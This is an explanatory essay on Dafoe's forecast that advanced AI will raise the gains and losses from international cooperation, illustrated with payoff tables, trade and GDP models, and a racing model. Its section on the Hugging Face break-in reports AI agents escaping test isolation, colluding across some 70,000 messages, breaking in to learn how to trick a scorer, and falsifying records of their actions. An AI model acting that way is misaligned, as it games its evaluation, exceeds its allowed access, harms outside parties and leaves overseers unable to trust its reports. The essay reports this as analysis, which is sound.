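# How advanced AI may raise the gains and losses from international cooperation, and how joint risks can be identified in advance

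## The claim and the terms it uses

International cooperation means that states adjust their actions to one another's so that each ends up better off than if all had acted alone. Familiar examples are trade agreements, arms control treaties and shared work against epidemics. Researchers in the young field of artificial intelligence (AI) governance study how states and societies can best manage the arrival of very capable AI. One of their questions is whether such systems will give states more to gain by cooperating and more to lose by failing to.

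*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is a research agenda for the field, published in August 2018 when Allan Dafoe was at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the work into what the technology can do, how firms and governments will compete and cooperate over it, and what arrangements would be ideal. The part on politics opens with the claim that advanced AI would probably "massively increase the potential gains from cooperation", as well as the potential losses from a lack of it. Dafoe therefore argues that politics should be conducted in a way that gives the best chance of finding mutual benefits and of spotting, far in advance, the shared risks that sensible policy could avert.

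That sentence contains two forecasts, that gains will grow and that losses will grow, and a recommendation based on them, that institutions should find both early. Either forecast could come true without the other. For example, AI might make war far more destructive while adding little to what states can earn by trading.

Dafoe asserts both forecasts in one sentence without deriving them. In his overview, twenty-two pages earlier, he had posed the same idea as a question, asking whether AI could make cooperation easier, either by raising the stakes in this way or by supplying advisers and mediators. He expects AI to help with health, science and climate change, and he lists four routes to catastrophe: entrenched totalitarian rule, great-power war, AI systems that do not share human values, and competition that erodes what people care about. These points could support the forecasts, but he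 never assembles them into an argument that the gains and losses from cooperation will grow. He warns in the preface that some of his sentences summarize a large body of thought and that he leaves many connections implicit, and this seems to be one of those sentences. He also chose to write about extreme risks for readers who care most about extreme stakes, which fits his use of "massively". It is less clear how far the claim holds for the more ordinary business of states.

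The recommendation also doesn't follow from the forecasts alone, because higher stakes make early knowledge more valuable only if states are able and willing to act on it. The forecasts concern *potential* gains and losses and don't predict how much states will actually secure. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe lists large stakes as only one of several conditions that make agreement more likely.

### "Advanced AI" at the end of 2026

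Dafoe used "advanced AI" loosely, for systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, without requiring that they match people at everything. The strongest general-purpose systems at the end of 2026 fit that description, and the term covers them and their more capable successors. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of the US company Anthropic. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI itself, with human researchers still in control (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on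 20 November, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI performs far worse in real work than the benchmark curves suggest. US companies lead, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with a score of 65, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Chinese companies are competing with them, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*,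 2026).

### Gains, losses and joint risks

Gains from cooperation are how much better off the parties are when all of them cooperate than when none does. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two industrial countries that have each put up trade barriers against the other's exports. Both would be more prosperous if they removed the barriers together, and that increase in prosperity is the gain from cooperation.

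Losses from non-cooperation are harms that the parties could have avoided by reaching an agreement. They include the waste caused by a rivalry but not the damage from an earthquake, which no treaty could stop. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain and Russia were rivals. Nicholson thought that if both countries built a line to the region of Seistan, the military advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The money both countries would have spent is the loss from non-cooperation. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. Nicholson thus left out the best joint outcome, which is the sort of oversight that Dafoe wants people to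 catch through politics.

A joint risk is a possible harm that would affect several states, whichever of them caused it. A new infectious disease is a clear example, because it crosses borders no matter where it starts. Dafoe similarly describes the dangers of AI as negative externalities, the economists' term for harm to people other than those responsible for it, and expects them to affect other countries and later generations. A joint risk becomes a loss from non-cooperation when the harm occurs and the states did not make an agreement that could have prevented it.

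States can see such an opportunity and still fail to take it. In a later paper, summarised in GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and his co-authors define a cooperation problem as one in which the parties have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Their global examples are peace, commerce and pandemic preparedness.

### The payoff table

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to show where the difficulty lies. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. To defect is to take the course that serves oneself at the other's expense, such as keeping a tariff while the other country drops its own. Axelrod uses these payoffs:

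| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each payoff has a customary letter, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997):

- T, the temptation, is what a state gets by defecting while the other cooperates (5).
- R, the reward, is what each gets if both cooperate (3).
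- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect (1).
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets by cooperating while the other defects (0).

The gain from cooperation is R − P, which is 3 − 1 = 2 for each state. The loss from non-cooperation is the same amount, and which term applies depends on where the states are today. Two countries with trade barriers are already at P, and an agreement would move them to R. Two countries that have so far avoided an arms race are somewhere near R, and a race would move them to P. In these terms, Dafoe forecasts that AI will raise R, lower P, or do both, any of which widens R − P. His sentence leaves out T and S, the payoffs of a state that cheats and of a state whose partner cheats.

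### The prisoner's dilemma

With the numbers above, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Nicholson's advice to build the railway rested on similar reasoning, that a line would give Britain an advantage if Russia didn't build one and save Britain from a much worse position if Russia did.

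Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story that gave the game its name. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both do worse than if both had stayed silent.

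The ranking T > R > P > S defines the game. Some writers add that R must be at least the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Only the ranking matters in a single round, but the sizes of the payoffs also matter when a state has to weigh how likely the other is to cooperate, or when the two states meet repeatedly. Dafoe's claim is about sizes, so a ranking alone cannot capture it.

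### The assurance game

The assurance game, or stag hunt, differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that R is larger than T, so a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too. The name stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a successful stag hunt is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0.

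If each hunter expects the other to stay for the stag, both stay, and if each expects the other to chase a hare, both chase hares. Either outcome is stable because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both hunters prefer the stag, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will stay. A hunter who thinks his partner will stay with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from hunting the stag and a certain 3 from hunting a hare, so the stag is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters.

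Jervis applies the stag hunt to states deciding whether to arm. A state in this position most prefers mutual disarmament, followed by being armed while others are not, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and finally being disarmed while others are armed. Two governments with these preferences both want mutual disarmament most, but they may still arm because each may suspect that the other has misread the situation or distrusts it in turn. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because a government that hears it has more reason to expect defection. Jervis adds that states face a problem the hunters do not, because a government cannot bind its successors. Even a rival that is content today may want something else in ten years.

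Which of the two games fits AI depends largely on T. Dafoe defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage, and such gains raise T, which moves the game towards the prisoner's dilemma. Governments choose by the payoffs they think they face, so their beliefs matter as much as the facts. If they came to believe that an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster even for the winner, T would fall. If it fell from 5 to below 3 in the table, with the other payoffs unchanged, the same governments would be in an assurance game.

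### Global public goods

Most cooperation involves more than two states, and much of it aims at a global public good, a benefit that all states enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Limits on fossil fuel use are an example. Economists call it free riding when a country burns as much as it likes but still enjoys the milder climate that other countries' restraint brings about.

A prisoner's dilemma with ten players shows why states may fail to cooperate even when all would gain. Suppose ten states can each spend 1 on a shared protection, and every contribution is worth 0.3 to each of the ten. If all contribute, each receives 3, a net gain of 2. But a state's own contribution brings it only 0.3, so any single state is 0.7 better off if it leaves the spending to the others. If all ten reason this way, none contributes and there is no protection.

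With some shared benefits, nobody gets much until enough parties have joined, and then everybody gets a great deal. In the extreme case, a single defector ruins the result, as one polluter may spoil a lake, and the game becomes a stag hunt with many hunters. Each party would gladly do its share if it could be sure that all the others would, but it is harder to be sure as the numbers grow. If each of nine partners has a 50% chance of cooperating, and they decide independently, the chance that all nine cooperate is 1 in 512.

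Dafoe uses the opposite term, global public bads, when discussing how states might avoid or end an AI race, a competition in which being ahead is worth so much that the parties give up caution for speed. Protection from the accidents of such a race would be a public good in the strict sense, because a state that spent nothing on it would be just as safe as the states that did. Dafoe lists political remedies ranging from unwritten norms, through agreements and treaties, to standing institutions that can check whether states comply. Norms can arise without anyone's explicit consent but tend to be crude. Treaties can define compliance precisely, and for that reason states must already cooperate a good deal before they can conclude one.

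## How advanced AI enlarges what states can gain together

AI could make every country richer without giving countries any more reason to cooperate. In the payoff table, the gain from cooperation was R − P, or 3 − 1 = 2. If AI adds 10 to both figures, the gain is still 13 − 11 = 2. If AI instead doubles both, the gain grows to 6 − 2 = 4. Dafoe's first forecast therefore holds only if states miss a growing part of AI's value when they act separately. They might miss it by failing to trade, to share what they could copy, or to fund safety together, or by rushing to build the same things separately.

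### Sharing what can be copied

Any number of people can use the same piece of software, and a further copy costs almost nothing. Suppose ten states each develop a medical program for a different disease, and each program is worth 1 unit to any state that has it. If every state keeps its program to itself, the total value is 10. If they share, each state has ten programs and the total is 100. AI enlarges this gain because it turns more kinds of expertise, such as reading scans or marking essays, into software.

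Farmers in Kenya and other East African countries already use an app called Nuru to identify diseases of cassava and potatoes. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* notes that the app relies on cloud computing and on satellite images, often from the American and European space agencies. Kenya is unlikely to launch satellites just to inspect its cassava, but an agency that has already taken the images loses little by letting one more country use them.

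A lot of copying happens without any agreement between governments, because researchers publish papers and some companies release their models for anyone to download. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and openly released models may help countries that lack the best chips. Cooperation adds only what companies and governments would otherwise hold back. That can still be a good deal. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that companies may restrict access to their models to prevent imitation, and may neglect the languages and needs of poorer customers. (Dafoe is one of the paper's eleven authors.)

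The example of the ten programs also slightly overstates the gain from sharing. Copying a large model costs little, but each use requires chips and electricity, so sharing a model with ten countries doesn't give them the means to run it.

### Trade in AI and its ingredients

Countries that cannot make AI can use it through trade, and the countries that do make it can import the inputs they cannot produce at home. According to the WTO, world trade in the goods that go into AI, from raw materials to chips, totaled $2.3 trillion in 2023.

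A country can capture some of the gains from trade by itself. For example, some low-income countries reserve the right to charge tariffs of up to 45% on these goods, and they could give up that right on their own. But no country can lift another's export controls. Ho and colleagues cite the controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. Suppliers of raw materials can also apply pressure. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) singles out rare earth elements, metals needed for many electronic products, as a point of friction. In these cases, cooperation gives a state access to things it cannot obtain alone, and some assurance that the access will last.

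Trade also seems to spread ideas between countries. WTO economists found that when two countries trade 10% more in services that can be delivered online, they cite each other's AI patents about 2.6% more. This is a correlation, and it may arise because countries that already work on similar technology trade more with each other.

### Safety research and common standards

A method that makes AI systems less likely to fail is a global public good once its developers publish it. Suppose a research programme would cost 3 and be worth 1 to each of ten states. No state would pay for it alone, though all ten would gain by sharing the cost equally. The benefit of such research should rise as people entrust AI with more serious work, because an accident would then do more damage.

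However, a state with a large AI industry might value the same programme at 4. It would then pay for the research by itself, and the other nine would benefit without any agreement. Leading AI companies also want systems that work as intended, so some of this research will happen anyway, and only the rest should count as a gain from cooperation. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They are unsure it would be worthwhile, because companies might refuse access to their models and the researchers might achieve more by staying at the companies. Rivals also cannot safely share every kind of safety research.

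Common standards become more useful as more countries adopt them. Ho and colleagues argue that such standards would spare each government the work of devising its own rules. They also argue that common standards would make exports easier, since developers may be unwilling to sell powerful AI to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. In a 2025 survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, companies named regulatory uncertainty as one of the main obstacles to using AI in trade.

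Standards are also easier to protect from free riders than research is, because members can shut out those who don't comply. States already close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could restrict AI imports in a similar way. But international bodies take a long time to agree on a standard, and an AI model can be out of date within a year.

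### Duplication and racing

If two states each spend 100 on a model that does the same job, a joint project could save them up to 100 in total. The real saving would be smaller, because they would lose some of the benefits of competition, which keeps prices down and leads rival teams to try different methods.

Rival states can waste more money by buying AI early than by duplicating each other's work. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A state that would pay 100 for a model today could therefore have it for 10 in two years. If two rivals both waited, neither would gain a lead, and together they would save 180. If only one waited, it would be behind for those two years. Each may therefore buy early, as Britain and Russia might have built their two railways to Seistan, and only an agreement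 would let them save the money.

The 180 is a generous figure. The states would go without the model's benefits for two years, and those benefits could be worth more than the saving. Costs also fall partly because developers keep building models and learning from them, so prices might fall more slowly if everyone waited. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition of states with its own advanced AI could slow a race without asking the leaders to stop, because falling behind would be less dangerous and states would have less reason to hurry.

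### What economic models add

Economists have estimated AI's benefits, though mostly the total. WTO economists used a model that balances supply and demand across all the world's markets to compare 2040 with and without further advances in AI. They assumed that AI would lower trade costs, for instance by easing paperwork and translation, and would raise productivity as it took over some tasks from workers. They based the average productivity gain on work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year.

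On these assumptions, AI raises world trade by 34 to 37% and world GDP by 12 to 13%. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) measures these gains against a world without AI-driven advances, not against trade today. The four scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up. The table gives the projected percentage rise in GDP by 2040.

| Scenario | World | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
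|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 12.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 13.7 |
| Digital infrastructure catches up | 12.2 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Infrastructure and use of AI catch up | 13.2 | 15.3 | about 14 | 12.4 |
| Production of AI services catches up | 12.2 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 |

Most of the gain appears in every row. The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only in whether poorer countries move closer to the leaders in how productively they use AI. Everyone gains from this catch-up, which adds 4.3 points to GDP in low-income countries, 1 point worldwide and only 0.2 points in high-income countries. The first row, in which poorer countries do not catch up, also assumes that AI mainly helps high-skilled workers, while the second and third assume that it mainly helps medium-skilled ones. Because these two effects cannot be separated, the first row does not show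 whether rich countries would gain more if nobody caught up.

In this model, about 1 point out of 13 depends on how widely people use AI. Cooperation could account for only part of that point, since countries can also lay cables and train workers on their own.

However, the scenarios do not vary trade barriers, which could matter much more. In the fourth row, poorer countries get better at producing AI services but gain almost nothing extra, because they can import AI instead. If rivalry between states cut off those imports, the loss could be severe, but the table doesn't show how large it would be. The WTO may well be right that governments must cooperate to prevent fragmented regulation if the benefits are to spread widely, but these four scenarios don't test that claim.

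Cerutti and colleagues come closer to an estimate of what restricted access would cost. They fed AI into the IMF's model of the world economy as a rise in productivity, and set its size in each region by a formula:

*regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access*

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect. Preparedness reflects factors such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it wants. With access at 1 everywhere, AI raises world GDP after ten years by 1.3% if productivity grows slowly and by nearly 4% if it grows fast. A second simulation assumes fast growth but cuts access to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, to represent export restrictions and geopolitical tension. GDP in those countries then rises by about 1 percentage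 point less than with full access, a loss of roughly a third of the gain for most of them. Output in the advanced economies and China is almost the same as with full access.

The restricted regions produce about 17% of world output, so a 1-point loss there is less than 0.2% of world GDP. The result also depends on the assumed figure of 0.5. The simulation leaves the two biggest rivals, the United States and China, with full access, so it cannot show what they would lose by cutting each other off.

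The two institutions' totals differ so much partly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI will take over. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to be profitable in 4.6% of tasks over ten years and estimates that it will raise productivity by about 0.7% in that time. Aghion and Bunel start from 60% of tasks, expect AI to be profitable in half of them, and estimate a gain of 6.8%. The totals also depend on which effects a model includes. In 2024 the WTO projected that AI would raise trade by 14% by 2040. A year later its economists added further effects, including a fast-growing trade in AI services, and projected an increase more than twice as large.

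Neither total includes much of what makes advanced AI different from earlier software. Aghion and Bunel leave out the possibility that AI will speed up the discovery of ideas, and the WTO notes that their estimate may be too low for that reason. This omission looks more serious now that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

In these models, the total benefit is large, but the part that depends on cooperation is small, at most about 1% of world GDP. That falls far short of the "massively" in Dafoe's forecast. For the forecast to hold, the large gains would have to come from things the models omit, such as keeping chips and AI services moving between rival blocs, preventing accidents, avoiding a race, or sharing scientific discoveries that AI has yet to make.

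### The larger-pie argument

Another reason to expect more cooperation is that additional wealth may matter less to states that already have a lot. If AI creates enormous wealth, a government may value half of it almost as much as all of it, and would then have little reason to risk its half by trying to take everything.

Suppose two states can either split a pie equally or gamble, with each having an even chance of winning all of it. Each values wealth *x* at ln(1 + *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit of wealth adds less value than the one before.

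- With a pie of 1, a sure half is worth ln 1.5, or 0.41. The gamble is worth half of ln 2, or 0.35. Splitting is better by about 0.06.
- With a pie of 100, a sure half is worth ln 51, or 3.93. The gamble is worth half of ln 101, or 2.31. Splitting is better by about 1.62.

A state would prefer the gamble only if its chance of winning were above about 58% with the small pie, or about 85% with the large pie. A modest lead might therefore tempt a government to gamble when the pie is small but not when it is large.

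The argument holds only if the value of extra wealth falls quickly as states grow richer. If states valued wealth at its square root, they would still prefer to split the pie, but they would gamble if their chance of winning were above about 71%, whatever the pie's size. Governments can also misjudge the odds. If two rivals each believe they have a 90% chance of winning, both will gamble even for the pie of 100, although they cannot both be right.

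The argument fails if states care only about rank, a case of what political scientists call relative gains. Suppose coming first is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and coming second 0. An equal split is a tie and gives each state 0.5, and a gamble at even odds also gives each an average of 0.5. The total to be divided no longer matters, and a government that thinks its chance of winning is even slightly above 50% will gamble.

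Most governments probably want both wealth and control. Suppose that the winner of the pie also gains control over the loser, and values that control separately. For the large pie, control would have to be worth more than 3.25 to make the gamble attractive, which is about 70% of the value of the whole pie. For the small pie, it would only have to be worth more than 0.12, or 17% of the pie's value. So the larger pie restrains a state that cares somewhat about control, provided that control hasn't become more valuable. Advanced AI might make it more valuable, because a winner that could use AI to make its dominance permanent would gain something that no earlier victor had. The argument therefore seems to give real but limited grounds for hope. It also assumes that both states would keep to the split.

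### Who might be left out

The payoff table has only two players, but a deal that benefits both can still be bad for the world. Suppose an agreement between A and B raises each state's payoff by 2 and lowers the payoff of a third state, C, by 5. A and B will sign because each is better off, even though the three states together lose 1.

With AI, this could happen if, for example, two leading states agreed to keep the most capable systems out of other hands, even if their safety reasons were sincere, or if they wrote technical standards to suit their own companies. Cerutti and colleagues' simulation of restricted access gives a rough idea of what exclusion could mean for poorer countries. The leaders' own output hardly changes in the simulation, so they might not mind. The economists describe wider access as a possible "win-win" because growth in poorer countries would also help rich ones,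 but that effect is slight in their results.

Poorer countries could be worse off even with full access to AI. Many of them hoped to grow by selling services such as transcription and customer support, and AI can now do part of that work. But AI can also help workers in poor countries overcome gaps in language or experience and compete for contracts abroad. WTO economists expect both effects and don't claim to know which will be larger. Gains will also be uneven within countries. In the WTO's projections, real wages rise for every group of workers, but the return on capital rises by about 14% relative to the average wage, so the owners of capital benefit most.

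Third countries have some bargaining power, since some supply minerals or cheap energy that AI companies need. The leading AI countries may also want their help with safety. If training costs keep falling, more states will be able to build a dangerous system, and an agreement between two countries won't restrain the others.

The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose would make use of that common interest. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and makes it available to countries that would otherwise go without. They base it on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. The Collaborative could do the same with AI companies, adapt systems to local languages and needs, and pay for training and infrastructure. It could also require countries to accept safety rules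 or limits on military AI before they get access, so C would receive something in return for its restraint.

Access alone would probably not bring the benefits, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD study, explains part of the reason. AI mostly raises productivity in knowledge-intensive services, which make up a small part of poorer economies, and many of these countries lack the digital infrastructure and skills to adopt it. When Cerutti and colleagues simulated raising every emerging and low-income country to the preparedness of the best in its group, the gap with rich countries narrowed but remained wide.

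A general-purpose system that helps a country design medicines may also help it design weapons, which is the harder problem for the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues accept that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. If the leading powers alone decided which states those are, the excluded countries would have reason to see the Collaborative as another deal made at their expense.

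## How advanced AI enlarges what states can lose together

Dafoe's second forecast is that advanced AI will give states more to lose by failing to cooperate. Harm can spread from one country to another in several ways, and the kind of agreement that could prevent it depends on how it spreads.

### How harm crosses borders

Some AI accidents can spread across borders on their own, because a system that escapes its developer can act on machines abroad through computer networks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the extreme case, loss of control, as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain a system's behavior, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. Other countries share the damage without having had any say in the precautions, while the profits go to the developer's country.

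When third parties misuse AI, the technology spreads across borders before the harm does. A criminal group can steal a model, download one that its makers have released, or wait until training one becomes cheap. Katzke and Futerman think that well-equipped states could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, despite strict security. If one state fails to protect a laboratory, both it and its rival may therefore suffer.

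Even a cyberattack that does little damage can start a conflict if the victim blames the wrong party. Suppose software from country A accidentally breaks into a power company in country B. B sees an intrusion from A's territory, takes it for an attack and retaliates. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, but only if B believes it.

States could also go to war over who gets ahead in AI, even without an accident or a mistake. One state may correctly conclude that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, and attack while it still can. Safety rules for developers would not remove that motive, because the state would still need some assurance about what its rival is building.

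### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's network over a weekend. An agent is an AI program that carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It treated the break-in as a hostile attack, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to law enforcement.

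The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had not meant to attack anyone. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI, they got online from 8 July through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

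The fullest account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and they were looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

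This is strong evidence that AI accidents can reach outside parties, since Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents also used an account at another company for storage and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, without breaching Modal itself.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Agents had reached the internet without permission in May. On 27 June staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

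The incident also shows how easily an accident can be mistaken for an attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Hugging Face could wait for an explanation, since a company that has been hacked changes its passwords and calls the police. If the agents had entered a military network during a crisis, a week might have been much too long to wait for that evidence. The military case is conjecture, and the two companies worked together once they knew what had happened.

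OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to copy the method and use groups of agents deliberately, which it calls a credible near-term threat. This is plausible because the agents have shown that such an attack can work. But OpenAI had removed the safeguards from the agents' models for a test, and the main model was a research model that it never intended to release. Attackers would first have to obtain comparable models.

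The break-in is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI shut the agents down. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, nevertheless wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The agents had cooperated on a scale she did not expect, and some had falsified parts of the records of their actions. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months. They could then extend it as the company handed them more of its work, until governments and armies depended on systems the agents controlled.

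"More than halfway" is her impression, not a measurement, and nothing that happened in July corresponds to the later steps. One reader objected that most ways AI might seize power seem out of reach within six months. But the limited damage is not very reassuring, because the agents were pursuing test scores, and the same abilities could have done more harm with a more harmful aim. METR also had to rely on AI, which it says is often unreliable, to read most of the agents' very long transcripts, so some details of its account may be wrong.

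### A spillover in numbers

OpenAI got any benefit from its test, but Hugging Face suffered part of the harm. States may be in the same position. Suppose that each of two states can take a step such as deploying a powerful system before its engineers have finished testing it. The step is worth 6 to the state that takes it and carries a 5% risk of a disaster in which both states would each lose 100. The two risks are independent.

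If only one state takes the step, it gains 6 and can expect to lose 5, so it comes out ahead by 1. Its neighbour can also expect to lose 5 and gains nothing. If both take the step, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. Each then gains 6 and can expect to lose 9.75, which leaves it at −3.75. (This assumes that a second disaster would do no further damage.)

| | B holds back | B takes the step |
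|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets 1 |
| **A takes the step** | A gets 1, B gets −5 | A gets −3.75, B gets −3.75 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B takes the step, A still does better by taking it too, since −3.75 is better than −5. An agreement to hold back would spare each state a loss of 3.75.

If the loss rises from 100 to 1,000 and both states know that the risk is 5%, they don't need an agreement. Taking the step now gains a state 6 but brings an expected loss of 50, so each state holds back to protect itself, whatever the other does. The dilemma arises only when the danger is moderate. With a loss of 100, the risk of each step has to be between roughly 3% and 6%. If it is lower, both states gain even when both take the step, and if it is higher, neither wants to take it.

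A state that believes the risk is 0.5% expects to lose 0.5% of 1,000, or 5, so it goes ahead as it did in the original example. If both states make this mistake, each has an actual expected payoff of 6 − 97.5 = −91.5. If only one makes it, the other can expect to lose 50, and its own caution can't prevent that.

Disagreement about a risk can therefore matter more than its size. The tenfold increase in the loss had no effect on a state that thought the disaster ten times less likely than it was. Persuading that state that the risk is above about 0.6% would be enough to stop it, even if it never accepted the true figure. A disagreement this large is quite possible with advanced AI, because experts are divided on how hard the most capable systems would be to control.

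### When developers race

In this example, neither state loses anything by letting the other get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which being first matters. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (the Greek letter mu). The larger μ is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners.
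2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.5. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 can win by lowering its safety level to 0.5, for a score of 0.7, but the world then faces a 50% chance of disaster.

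A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* equally placed teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

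*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2, maximum enmity and two teams, *s* is 1 and there is no risk. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

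| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, with μ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

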